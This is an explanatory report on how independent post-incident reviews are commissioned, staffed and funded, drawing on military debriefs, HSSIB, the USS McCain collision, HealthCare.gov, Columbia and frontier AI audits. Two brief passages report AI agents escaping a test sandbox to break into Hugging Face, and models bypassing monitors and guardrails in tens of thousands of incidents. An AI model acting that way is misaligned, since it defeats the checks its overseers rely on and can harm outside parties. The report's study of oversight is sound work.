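# Independence and staffing of reviews after failed technology deployments

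## What a post-incident review is and what makes it independent

A post-incident review is an organised inquiry into a failure. Hospitals hold them when a patient receives the wrong drug, airlines when an aircraft crashes, and software companies when a service is down for a day. Insiders, outsiders or a mixture of both can run the review, which can take an afternoon or several years. It usually produces an account of the events, an explanation and some recommendations. The commissioner is the person or body that orders the review, appoints the reviewers and receives their report. The terms of reference are a written document that sets out the review's questions, the period it covers, the reviewers' powers and access, the deadline and the rules of publication.

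Many post-incident reviews follow a failed deployment, in which someone puts a technology to use, or tests it where it can reach real systems, and it causes harm or does not work as intended. Including such tests in the definition matters mostly for artificial intelligence (AI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls a general-purpose AI model "frontier" when its performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A sandboxed test runs an agent in a computer environment isolated from live systems, so that its mistakes harm nobody.

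For the purposes of a review, a test that reaches real systems is a deployment, whatever the developer intended. AI agents sometimes get out of the sandbox they are tested in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Brundage and colleagues use "deploy" only for making a system available for direct, economically relevant use, inside or outside the company, which would exclude a test. But they also point out that a model can do harm without any external release, and the owner of a breached server has the same losses whether the agent was doing paid work or being evaluated.

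### Three kinds of inquiry

People use "review", "investigation" and "post-mortem" loosely, and a commissioner can easily order one kind of inquiry while expecting the product of another.

An after-action review is a structured discussion, held soon after an event by the people who took part in it. The U.S. Army's *After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) describes it as a guided analysis of an organisation's performance, led by a facilitator and intended to improve future performance. In its material on the Army's practice, NWCG (2023), the American coordinating group for wildfire agencies, lists the four questions that participants discuss: what did we set out to do, what actually happened, why did it happen, and what are we going to do next time? Army guidelines give about half of the time to the last question. Participants are meant to work out their own improvements, and the Army's current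 training circular still uses the term "self-discovery", according to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025).

A safety investigation also looks forward, but specialists run it and keep it separate from blame and punishment. The best-known version is in civil aviation. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that prevention is the sole objective of an air accident investigation under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. Anyone who wants to apportion blame or liability must do so in separate proceedings, according to the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. England's counterpart for medicine is the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). The *Health and Care Act 2022* bars it from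 assessing blame, civil or criminal liability, or whether a regulator should act against an individual. Its reports may not name the people involved in an incident without their consent.

An accountability investigation establishes who was responsible, and its findings can go to a disciplinary panel or a court. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one example, the US Air Force's accident investigation board, as a legal proceeding that lasts several months and ends in a public report, which can serve as grounds for discipline. Because the findings could damage someone's career, investigators have to prove them, which takes time.

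After-action reviews, safety investigations and accountability investigations examine the same event for different reasons. Suppose a nurse clicks past a dosage warning and a patient gets ten times the right dose. All three need the nurse's account of what happened. In an after-action review, the ward team works out what to do differently on the next shift. A safety investigator tries to find out why the warning looked exactly like the thirty harmless ones she had dismissed that morning. An accountability investigator asks whether she or the manager who cancelled her training broke a rule.

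### Why one body rarely does all three well

A witness will say less to someone who can punish her. In *How Privileged Safety Information Safeguards Mission Readiness*, Segura gives the US Air Force's version of this argument, which is that without a promise that their words will be used only for prevention, witnesses' candour "would depend on their own calculation of personal risk". The investigator then doesn't learn why the wrong action seemed sensible at the time, which only the witness knows.

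HSSIB follows the same principle under the name "safe space" or protected disclosure. HSSIB says the aim is to let people speak to its investigators without fear that anyone will use their evidence against them. Anyone at HSSIB who knowingly or recklessly discloses protected material commits an offence, and courts, employment tribunals and professional regulators cannot normally admit its reports as evidence. The High Court may admit a report, however, if it decides that the interests of justice outweigh the damage to patient safety and the risk of deterring future witnesses.

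That exception became a problem when the UK government proposed to abolish HSSIB and move its work into a "discrete" unit of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates and inspects English health care. Penny Dash, the chair of NHS England, had recommended the merger in a review that found too many overlapping safety bodies. But the CQC objected. As Patient Safety Learning (2026) reported, it told a parliamentary committee that its regulatory arm might ask the High Court to admit a confidential report while its investigatory arm opposed the request, which would put the CQC on both sides of one case. Its board would also be responsible for a unit whose information it could not see. In written evidence quoted in Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*, the commission said it had yet to determine whether any workable arrangement could completely resolve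 the conflict.

Ministers thought the safe space could survive the move. In the July debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026), the health minister Karin Smyth agreed that staff were afraid to speak up, and said that what HSSIB had learned about giving them a safe space had to be a core part of the work. Patient safety managers doubted whether staff would keep trusting the protection even if its wording stayed the same, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The government dropped the plan in October 2026, and HSSIB will now keep its current legal status, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet.

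The CQC's objection deserves some weight because the commission was arguing against an enlargement of its own remit, although it was also worried about its reputation. The evidence that secrecy improves safety is weaker. Segura credits the Air Force's privilege with helping to bring aviation mishap rates to historic lows. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, pointed to a century of air accident investigation in her testimony in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*. Both speak for organisations that rely on the protection, and neither separates its effect from that of better aircraft and better training. It seems very likely that people talk more freely when what they say can't be used against them, but nobody in the English debate could say how many accidents this prevents.

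Protecting information can also prevent anyone from acting on it. The CQC feared that in a combined organisation it would hold information about a "potential risk to patient safety on which we cannot take action". One way to reduce this problem is to protect what people say in confidence and share everything else. The US Air Force takes this approach by running two boards after a serious crash. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) explains that the safety board hands over all its factual findings but withholds confidential testimony and its own deliberations.

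### Six questions to ask of any review

A no-blame purpose does not make a review independent. In *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article on air accident inquiries, the two appear as separate requirements, which together let investigators see crucial evidence and reach their own conclusion about the cause. And independence is itself several things. A commissioner, or a reader with the finished report in hand, can take it apart like this:

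1. Who appoints the reviewers?
2. Who pays them?
3. Who sets the questions?
4. Who controls the evidence?
5. Who can change or stop the report?
6. What part did the reviewers have in the failure?

A review body can have a good answer to one of these questions and a bad answer to another, as HSSIB shows, even though Parliament designed it to be independent. Its investigators act on HSSIB's authority, not the hospital's. But its money comes from Parliament in whatever amount the health secretary considers appropriate, according to NHS Providers' *Sections 109-135; Schedules 13, 14 and 15*, so a minister who answers for the health service also decides how much funding its investigators get. HSSIB chooses which incidents to investigate, using criteria it must publish, but the same minister can order an investigation and set the date of its report.

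HSSIB is in a much stronger position when it gathers evidence. Its investigators can enter a hospital, copy records, seize equipment and require people to answer questions. Anyone who intentionally obstructs a search, or ignores a demand for information without reasonable excuse, faces a fine. People may withhold answers and documents that might incriminate them, would put a patient at risk or are covered by legal privilege (broadly, confidential dealings with their lawyers). HSSIB must publish a report when it finishes an investigation. It must first send a draft to anyone the report could harm, and if it does not take their comments into account, it must explain why to them. They cannot veto the report. If HSSIB abandons an investigation, it must publish its reasons.

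On prior involvement, HSSIB does not run or regulate the hospitals it investigates. The merger would have weakened this separation too, because inspectors who had passed a hospital as safe would have belonged to the same organisation as the people investigating why it wasn't.

Outside assessors of AI companies usually have much weaker protection for their independence. Brundage and colleagues, who cover audits in general, including reviews after serious incidents, found that most assessments run under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that developers can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication. They also explain that even if a company promises the same fee whatever the findings, the assessor may still suspect that the next contract, or continued access to the company's systems, depends on being agreeable.

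### A review that passes on money and fails on access

Suppose a hospital moves its operating theatres onto new scheduling software on a Monday. By Friday the software has booked two surgeons into the same theatre fourteen times, and nineteen patients have disappeared from the list. The regional health authority, which neither chose nor sold the software, hires a retired systems engineer to find out why. It pays her a fixed fee in advance. She has never worked for the hospital or the vendor and owns no shares in either. The review looks independent by the tests of money, appointment and prior involvement.

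Then she asks for the logs, the automatic record of every change to the schedule. They are on the vendor's servers, and the hospital's contract makes them confidential. The vendor sends her a spreadsheet of the entries staff typed in that week and offers a two-hour demonstration. The hospital's IT director decides whom she may interview. She finds dozens of typing errors in the spreadsheet and reports in good faith that staff had too little training. With the logs, she would have found within an hour that a nightly clean-up routine was deleting bookings for patients who shared a surname.

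A reader who checks only the engineer's fee will trust her report. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should count the refusal against it. At the least, the engineer should have written on her first page that the vendor had withheld the logs and that the cause had not been established.

### Knowledge and distance

If the vendor's lead developer did the review instead, he would recognise the routine in the logs because he wrote it, and he would find the cause by lunchtime. He would also have to decide whether to tell his employer's customer that his own code cancelled nineteen operations.

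The people who know a system best have usually built it, approved it, operated it or invested in it. People without a stake have to learn it from scratch, often from the insiders whose work they are judging. Brundage and colleagues describe the same trade-off in AI. A company's account of itself draws on inside access but lacks credibility, while outside assessors may be free of conflicts but see too little to judge the risk. How much knowledge and independence a review needs depends on what it has to find out. Finding a fault deep in the code requires detailed knowledge of the system. Independence matters more when the issue is whether managers ignored a warning, and a competent outsider with access to the emails can establish much of what happened.

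In frontier AI, it is unusually hard to find reviewers who are both independent and expert, because many of the experts own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose their holdings. Where a long cooling-off period would rule out too many people, they would let recent employees of AI companies join as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, under a lead who is responsible for the whole audit. They acknowledge that a lead could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and suggest that leads sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

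## How armed forces review their own failures

The after-action review began as a replacement for a bad review method. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) recounts how umpires used to decide who had won the US Army's mock battles. An umpire watching an attack on a defended position would guess the outcome from the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the fighting ended, the senior umpire announced the result and lectured the soldiers on their mistakes. The soldiers resented the lectures and often didn't believe them, since the umpires had rarely had a good view of what happened.

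The Army improved the evidence available to its review meetings before it improved how the meetings were run. In 1971 a board of officers looked into a laser system for registering hits. The system would take at least twelve years to build and field, so the Army Research Institute built a cheap substitute. Each soldier wore a number on his helmet and carried a rifle with a telescope. To "shoot" an opponent, he read the opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller, who passed it to a controller on the other side. This left much less room for argument about who had been hit. In early trials of this kind of equipment, soldiers began meeting on their own initiative to work out what had happened.

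In the mid-1970s the institute's researchers turned such meetings into a method. They borrowed from S. L. A. Marshall, an Army historian who led soldiers through group interviews about Second World War battles right after the fighting. He and his colleagues held more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone. Meliza worked for the institute, so this account comes partly from the people who invented the method.

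The U.S. Army set out its method for after-action reviews in Training Circular 25-20 (1993), which calls for soldiers to "discover for themselves" what happened and why. *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007) reports that people sometimes overlook this in practice. The current doctrine is in *FM 7-0 Training* (2021), and the Army added a detailed guide, Training Circular 7-0.1, in 2025.

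### How a review runs

Planning for the review starts before the event. Under the U.S. Army's field manual, the commander decides who will lead the review, who will supply information, which parts of the operation it will cover, who will attend, and when and where they will meet. The commander of the unit under review therefore makes the same kinds of decisions that a commissioner makes for a larger review.

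A formal review needs a prepared site, visual aids and support staff, while a squad leader can hold an informal one with very few resources during a break in the action. Morrison and Meliza give typical lengths of 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon, about an hour for a company and about two hours for a battalion. Everyone in a squad or platoon takes part. In larger units, where some people have to keep working, the commander may invite only the leaders and other key people.

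The facilitator can come from inside or outside the unit. Morrison and Meliza say the facilitator is usually an outside trainer who controlled and observed the exercise. At the National Training Center in California and the Army's other combat training centres, these outsiders are called observer-controllers. The Army wants evaluators who have done the job they are judging and who rank at least as high as the leader they assess. If a commander has to choose between rank and experience, the Army prefers experience. For example, a staff sergeant who has served as a tank platoon sergeant is a better choice to evaluate a platoon than a more senior sergeant who hasn't.

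During the exercise, facilitators and evaluators stand where the most important tasks will happen and write down what they see and hear, timing each observation so that they can combine their notes later. For a formal review, the senior evaluator also collects accounts from subordinate units, neighbouring units and the opposing force (the soldiers who play the enemy). The facilitator puts all of this in chronological order, picks the events that matter most for the unit's training objectives, and rehearses the review. At the training centres, reviews of battalions and brigades also rely heavily on computer-generated statistics, according to Salter and Klein.

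The discussion then follows the four questions. To establish what the unit set out to do, the leader restates the mission and the commander's guidance, or has junior leaders restate them, which quickly shows whether they understood the plan. In a formal review, the opposing force's commander also explains his plan. The facilitator then asks open questions about what happened and gathers as many views as possible, from the riflemen's to the opposing force's. The participants next decide what went right and wrong, and finally what to do differently and who is responsible for each change.

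Morrison and Meliza give an invented example in which a tank platoon fails to provide covering fire and the enemy destroys a second platoon as it crosses open ground. An umpire would have told the first platoon that it had failed. In the review, the company first agrees that the plan required that platoon to be in position to fire, even though nobody had spelled this out. Then someone mentions that the first platoon arrived late. The company can now work on the more useful problem of how to make sure nobody starts crossing until the covering platoon is ready.

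At the end of the review, the facilitator sums up and leaves so the unit can talk privately. The unit always records its lessons, and may retrain immediately or rewrite its standing procedures.

### Why rank is set aside

The Army has the facilitator tell participants at the start of a review that nobody has all the information, whatever their rank, and that they may disagree respectfully. A lieutenant who planned an attack, for example, may never have seen where it went wrong. The facilitator also tries to draw in soldiers who seem reluctant to talk. When discussing a mistake, participants concentrate on what went wrong. If they have to identify someone, they name the post, such as "the platoon leader", rather than the person.

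These rules can't remove differences in rank, so a corporal who says the captain's order made no sense still works for that captain afterward. According to the field manual, participation depends on the "command climate", and a facilitator who visits for a week has little influence over it.

Outside facilitators also find it hard not to lecture. Salter and Klein, working under contract to the Army, observed forty platoon and company reviews at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, some live and some on video, and compared them with the 1993 circular. Some were close to perfect. But many of the most proficient observer-controllers still supplied too much information and turned the discussion into a critique, sometimes because they felt obliged to get through all their slides. The researchers call their sample very limited and don't say how often this happened. Still, these facilitators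 were trained and worked at a centre that specialises in the method, so a hospital or software company that copies it will probably do worse.

The method also lacks much of what an investigation needs. A facilitator can't take sworn evidence or demand documents, and the review doesn't assign blame. The unit keeps the written report, in whatever form the commander chooses, and sends it to the next higher commander. That commander may comment on it and pass it on within the Army, but no one has to publish any of it.

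The after-action review is also limited in scope, because the unit measures itself against the commander's intent and the Army's task standards. If a company's new radios cut out whenever two transmit at once, the soldiers in the room can and should agree to take turns. But they can't question the engineer who designed the radio or the official who accepted it after a weak test. If they record the fault in their report, another office has to decide whether to investigate.

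### What the studies of debriefs measured

There is good evidence that after-action reviews, which researchers often call debriefs, improve performance. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled the results of 31 studies, which contained 46 separate samples and 2,136 individuals or teams. Those who debriefed outperformed the comparison groups by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 after excluding three studies with unusually large effects. The average session lasted only about 18 minutes.

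Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also express the result as a 25 per cent improvement. Their percentages match the number of percentiles a typical participant would gain if scores follow a bell curve. With d = 0.67, a team in the middle of the comparison group would rise to about the 75th percentile, but it would not necessarily complete a quarter more tasks or make a quarter fewer mistakes.

The design of the studies calls for some caution. Many did not assign people to debriefs at random. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations and only six from real work, where the effect was somewhat smaller, at 0.56. The effect was 1.07 in studies that used subjective ratings and 0.58 in those that used objective measures, which suggests that some of the apparent gain reflects raters' impressions rather than actual improvement.

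A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) pooled 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79 across several measures of training success. QIC-WD, an American centre for research on the child welfare workforce, summarises their work in *After-Action Reviews* (2021), which reports gains in attitudes, knowledge, teamwork and task performance. Here too, most of the rigorous studies took place in training.

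The evidence is much less clear on whether a team needs an outside facilitator. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 for debriefs with a facilitator and 0.25 for those without, but the second figure comes from only two samples, with 53 participants or teams between them. Without the three outlying studies, the figure for facilitated debriefs falls to 0.53. Keiser and Arthur found the reverse for teams. According to QIC-WD, reviews of team performance worked better when the team led them itself, while individuals did better with an expert in the subject.

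Boet, Bould and colleagues (2013) compared the two directly in *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education*. They put 40 operating-room teams through a simulated crisis, had each debrief with an instructor or on its own, and tested them again. The teams improved, with no significant difference between the two kinds of debrief. This makes a threefold advantage for facilitators hard to believe, though it doesn't prove the two kinds are equally good.

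Findings also conflict on whether recordings make reviews more effective. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis, debriefs with video or other electronic playback had an effect of 0.66, and those without had 0.62. They suggest that the debriefs in these studies may have been good enough not to need playback. Keiser and Arthur, who analyzed more studies, found that reviews were particularly effective when participants had an objective record instead of relying on memory. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* examined 91 studies and found that most treated the technology as a side issue.

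The larger problem for a commissioner is that these studies all measured how well people performed after a debrief, and none tested whether participants had found the true cause of a disaster. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also defined debriefs as non-punitive, so they excluded any exercise whose main purpose was to judge people. The results therefore support holding a quick, blame-free discussion after a failure, but they can't show that it would uncover a design fault or that the people responsible would admit to it. A recording probably matters more in an inquiry into a failure than in training, because some witnesses have a reason to misremember.

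### Separate boards for serious accidents

Armed forces go beyond a group discussion when an aircraft crashes or someone dies. The US Air Force uses the separate safety and accident boards described earlier. The safety board keeps confidential testimony to itself, so the accident board has to take its own testimony, from witnesses who know it may be used against them.

Each board has a president, normally a senior officer. After a serious aircraft crash, US law requires most of the accident board's voting members, or its only member if there is just one, to come from outside the unit that had the accident. This prevents a squadron from judging itself, but the inquiry stays within the Air Force. Air Force commanders appoint the board, and other Air Force offices bought the aircraft and decided how many hours the pilot would train. An officer from another base risks nothing by criticizing a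 careless mechanic, but may find it harder to write that his own service's headquarters caused the crash.

The Army usually establishes facts and responsibility through an investigation under Army Regulation 15-6. A commander appoints an investigating officer in a memorandum that sets out the questions to answer and serves as the terms of reference. The officer interviews witnesses, often under oath, and makes findings that the evidence shows are more likely than not to be true. The commander can then approve, reject or change the findings.

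Rank matters in these investigations, although after-action reviews try to set it aside. The investigating officer should normally be senior to anyone whose conduct is in question, because a captain can't easily interrogate a colonel. This arrangement works when a sergeant may have skipped a safety check. But if the unit was exhausted because its commander had cancelled rest days, he should refer the matter to a higher commander. Otherwise he would choose the investigator, set the questions and have the final say on the findings.

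### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured in the collision. The destroyer had a recently installed bridge system with touch screens for steering and throttle control. Both the Navy and an outside agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigated, so their reviews can be compared.

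The Navy's report on the collision, published in November 2017, gives a detailed account of how it happened and is hard on the crew. A few minutes before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed. He ordered him to keep the steering and hand the throttles to the sailor at the next station. In the confusion, the crew transferred the steering as well. When the helmsman's controls stopped responding, he reported that the ship had lost steering, but the sailor beside him had control of it without knowing.

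The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. The controls for the two propeller shafts were not linked, and the sailor slowed only the left one. For more than a minute the right shaft kept turning at its old speed, which helped swing the ship left into the tanker's path.

The Navy blamed poor seamanship, leadership and knowledge of the controls. Some of the sailors on the bridge were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which had a different steering system, and nobody had trained them properly on this ship's. Even the senior person responsible for training standards did not fully understand how to transfer steering between stations. The captain had also delayed calling up a larger and more experienced bridge team, against the advice of his officers. In 2018 he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

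The Navy also looked beyond its sailors' mistakes, ordering a wider inquiry, the Comprehensive Review, into four accidents involving its ships in the western Pacific in 2017. The admiral in charge of Fleet Forces Command led the review, which found that demand for ships had left too little time for training and maintenance, and that commanders had come to accept lapsed certifications as routine. It also recommended that the Navy take account of human performance when it automates equipment. A separate panel, appointed by the Navy secretary and led by a businessman and a retired admiral, concluded in December 2017 that the Navy had gradually come to treat such shortcuts as normal.

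The NTSB lets interested parties help it gather facts but not write its conclusions. In its 2019 report, it agreed with the Navy about the mechanism of the collision but named a different probable cause, the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It listed the crew's confusion and their failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering as contributing factors.

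The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen system had made the operators' errors more likely, whereas the Navy's collision report treated the confusing controls mainly as something the sailors should have known how to use. The crew had also been steering in a backup manual mode, which allowed one station to take over the steering without the other's agreement. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and that the Navy apply an established standard for human-centred design to its bridge equipment.

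The NTSB added to the Navy's findings, but less than a reader of the two collision reports alone would think. The Navy's investigators had already worked out the sequence of events, and in its wider reviews the Navy had already criticised its own oversight and training. The NTSB's clearest addition was its analysis of the console. It also named the Navy's oversight as the cause of these ten deaths, whereas the Navy had split its self-criticism between one report about the crew and others about the fleet. The NTSB's independence may explain the difference, but it also had well over a year longer, could read everything the Navy had published, and employs specialists in how people use machines. One collision isn't enough evidence to tell which of these explains the difference.

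The NTSB was only partly responsible for the changes that followed. Within months of the collision, long before the NTSB's report, the Navy had set up a new command to check the readiness of its ships based in Japan and told its warships to broadcast their positions in busy waters. In August 2019 it announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with the touch-screen system. The admiral in charge of the shipbuilding programme said the decision followed fleet surveys, which the Navy had carried out after its own Comprehensive Review. Sailors had overwhelmingly said they preferred mechanical controls.

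## Who should commission the review and who should pay

The Navy ordered most of the reviews of the McCain collision, although it had trained the crew and accepted the touch screens. Organisations often commission reviews of their own failures because they usually have the money, the records and the authority to make people answer questions. But a commissioner who wants to steer the findings can do most of the steering before the first interview, by choosing the reviewers and the questions.

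That temptation is stronger the closer the commissioner was to the failure. The manager who ran the technology is the closest, followed by the organisation's board, an inspector general, a commission set up for the one event and a permanent investigating body. A more distant commissioner finds it easier to criticise senior people but usually knows less about the system.

### The responsible manager

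The manager of a failed deployment can order a review the same day. She knows which engineers to ask, can open the logs without permission and can fix the fault before anyone writes a report. Most failures will get no other review. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails, without any known tangible harm. No outside commission could review that many. But most of the results are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the companies are picking out the serious incidents.

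Problems arise when the manager's own decisions help explain the failure, for example if she chose the launch date or cut two weeks from the testing. This can affect the review even if she is honest, because she will naturally ask what went wrong after the system went live and may never think to ask why it was launched.

If any of the review's questions concern a decision that a manager made or approved, her superior should commission the review. The Army's practice of passing an investigation to a higher commander works just as well in a hospital or a software company. When a manager commissions a review of her own decisions, the report's timeline often begins on the day of the failure, every cause lies below her level, and the main remedy is more training for junior staff.

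### The board of directors

A company's board can dismiss the chief executive, so managers find it hard to refuse its requests for documents. The board can also pay for a review without using the budget of the department that failed, and act on the findings at its next meeting.

A board that commissions a review may have approved the launch itself. Suppose a bank's board agrees to move two million accounts to a new computer system over one weekend, and customers can't get at their money for a week. The directors will readily ask why the head of technology told them the system was ready, but they may be slower to ask why none of them wanted to see the test results, particularly if customers are suing and a frank answer could end up in court. Boards often give such a review to a law firm, which may be able to keep the report out of court.

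A board that commissions a review of a launch it approved has a conflict of interest, and the list of interviewees may show its effect. If the reviewers spoke to forty managers and no directors, they probably had no mandate to examine the board. The company may also have published only its own summary of the report. A board can reduce the conflict by handing the review to directors who joined after the decision and by giving the reviewers the minutes and papers of its meetings. If every director voted for the launch, someone outside the board should commission the review.

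### An inspector general: HealthCare.gov

An inspector general works inside a government department, with a permanent staff of auditors and investigators and a legal duty to look for waste and mismanagement. The staff know the department well but don't run its programmes.

HealthCare.gov is the US government's website for buying private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It opened on 1 October 2013 and immediately suffered outages and malfunctions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the US health department, managed the project. That December the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, called for a review by the department's inspector general, according to Fierce Healthcare. The inspector general's office examined the project in a series of audits and evaluations. HHS OIG (2016), a case study, was the broadest of these and covers the five years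 from the passage of the Act to the end of the second enrolment period in February 2015.

The investigators had very good access. They interviewed 86 people, including the secretary, the head of CMS and representatives of four contractors, and used software to search about 2.5 million documents, among them emails, status reports and contracts. They disclose two limits, which are that they chose whom to interview and did not speak to everyone involved, and that CMS provided the documents in response to the investigators' search terms. The investigators therefore still relied on the agency under review to hand over its files, but writing the search terms put them in a much better position than a reviewer who has to accept whatever the agency selects.

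The most important finding was that nobody was clearly in charge. The health department first gave the project to a small new office, then moved it into CMS after ten months. The move put most of the policy staff in one division and the technical staff in another, while a third division managed the contracts. CMS spent so long on policy that it left too little time to build the website, and it was still changing the requirements in 2013. It also managed the main development contract badly. A much simpler site that a small team had built earlier, in three months and for about $17 million, may have made the job look easier than it was.

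HHS OIG found that several bodies had raised concerns, but that people at CMS either didn't pass the warnings on in full or didn't act on them. CMS leaders and staff became resistant to bad news and never seriously considered a delay. If those leaders had commissioned the review, it might well have found the overloaded servers and the rushed testing, but it would have been much less likely to find their own refusal to listen.

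The case study also has weaknesses typical of an inspector general's work, including how long it took. The office released it on 23 February 2016, more than two years after the launch (Bliss, 2016, *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Finance*). CMS and its contractors had got the site working for most users within two months, so the case study could help only with later projects.

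The review also covered only the health department, CMS and their contractors. The investigators describe the political fights and uncertain funding that made the job harder, but they did not set out to judge what anyone in Congress or the White House had done. An inspector general normally has this limitation, which becomes serious when the decision that mattered was made outside the department.

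Finally, the recommendations were mild. The office drew ten lessons, such as assigning clear leadership and encouraging staff to report problems. CMS agreed with the office's call to keep applying them and listed improvements it had already made. An agency can accept advice like this without committing to anything an outsider could check a year later.

### An ad hoc commission: Columbia

When a failure is large enough, a government may set up a commission solely to investigate it. The government can choose members to suit the problem and give them a scope that no department's own watchdog would have. But someone has to write the commission's rules during the emergency, and this is often the person who runs the organisation under review.

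On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA, the US space agency, had drawn up an emergency plan that provided for an outside investigating board and identified most of its members by job title, including the Air Force's chief of safety and the commander of the Naval Safety Center. This let NASA set up the board quickly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Investigation* (2003) records that NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated the board about an hour and a half after controllers lost contact with the shuttle. It held its first official meeting the next evening.

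The board was fast but not very independent of NASA. O'Keefe chose its chairman, a retired admiral named Harold Gehman, and gave one of the eight voting seats to the director of a NASA research centre. NASA's head of safety and its chief engineer were non-voting members who helped to set the board up. Under the charter in SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003), a small group of senior NASA officials, including the head of the Office of Space Flight, would select the task force that carried information between the board and NASA's working groups, subject to O'Keefe's approval.

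Members of Congress objected within days. SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* reports that Representative Bart Gordon and 16 colleagues wrote to President Bush on 6 February, asking him to follow the model of the Challenger inquiry, a presidential commission. O'Keefe responded the following week by removing "any reference of NASA oversight or review", dropping the deadline and providing for public release, according to *NASA adjusts independent panel after Congressional criticism* (2003). Gordon called this a step in the right direction but inadequate. SpaceNews reported that Representative Sherwood Boehlert argued at a joint hearing of Congress that O'Keefe and Gehman had sincerely promised independence, but that the charter's wording still didn't guarantee it.

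The board was dissatisfied too, and in its first week had proposed rewriting its charter. O'Keefe signed the new version on 18 February, after three drafts. It gave the board its own staff, budget and records, and let Gehman appoint more members. The board could publish minority reports, and it would release its findings to NASA, Congress, the White House, the astronauts' families and the public at the same time. The new charter also gave the board final authority over the NASA staff helping it, according to Fox News' *Rules Governing Columbia Investigative Board Changed to Reflect Independence From NASA*.

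The board then added five members, bringing it to 13. The new members included a Nobel laureate in physics, a space historian and Sally Ride, the first American woman in space. Officials said the last three appointments were partly meant to strengthen the board's independence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Team Investigating Columbia to Add 3 Members* (2003). On 25 February Gehman asked O'Keefe to remove from the investigation the senior managers who had prepared and run Columbia's flight. O'Keefe did so, and the two non-voting NASA officials also returned to their normal jobs.

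The Columbia Accident Investigation Board could not have investigated a machine as complicated as the shuttle without NASA's help. More than 120 staff and some 400 NASA engineers supported it, according to its *Executive Summary*. But the board had its own technical experts to decide which of NASA's analyses needed checking and to run separate tests. It first kept its documents on a NASA database, but later found this unacceptable and had the Justice Department set up a server that NASA's task force couldn't read. A reviewer with less money can also use insiders' knowledge, repeat some of their work and keep its notes where the insiders can't read them.

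The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's investigation lasted nearly seven months. The physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank after lift-off and breached the heat protection on the left wing. The board was convinced that the shuttle programme's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, it traced the organisational causes to the compromises that won approval for the shuttle, years of tight resources, schedule pressure and the habit of treating an experimental craft as a routine one.

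In its first briefings to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA described a safety culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) concluded that this did not reflect reality, and that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence.

We can't know whether the board would have reached the same conclusions under its first charter. Several of its original members were professional accident investigators and might have insisted on them anyway. But congressional committees had asked for an investigation of the whole shuttle programme since its beginning, and this probably mattered as much as the change of membership, because a board with a narrower task could have stopped after explaining the foam.

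Gehman's board became independent because members of Congress complained loudly, its chairman pushed for it and the administrator gave way. An ad hoc commission after a less famous accident may have none of these advantages. A reader can judge such a commission's independence by comparing its original terms of reference with the final version and checking who asked for the changes.

A powerful chairman has drawbacks as well. A participant writing in The Space Review recalls that Gehman removed some material very late in the editing, against the wishes of several people who had worked on it. Gehman also left it to NASA and Congress to judge individual responsibility. That fits a safety investigation, but anyone who wanted an accountability investigation still had to find someone to conduct it.

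Once a temporary commission has reported, it has no staff left to check whether anyone follows its advice. According to Warwick, the Columbia board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. The board said it had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

### A standing body: the Cyber Safety Review Board

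A permanent investigating body already has members and rules when a failure happens, so nobody has to negotiate a charter in a hurry. It can also check later what has changed. The United States tried a version of this for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), set up in 2022 under an executive order by President Biden.

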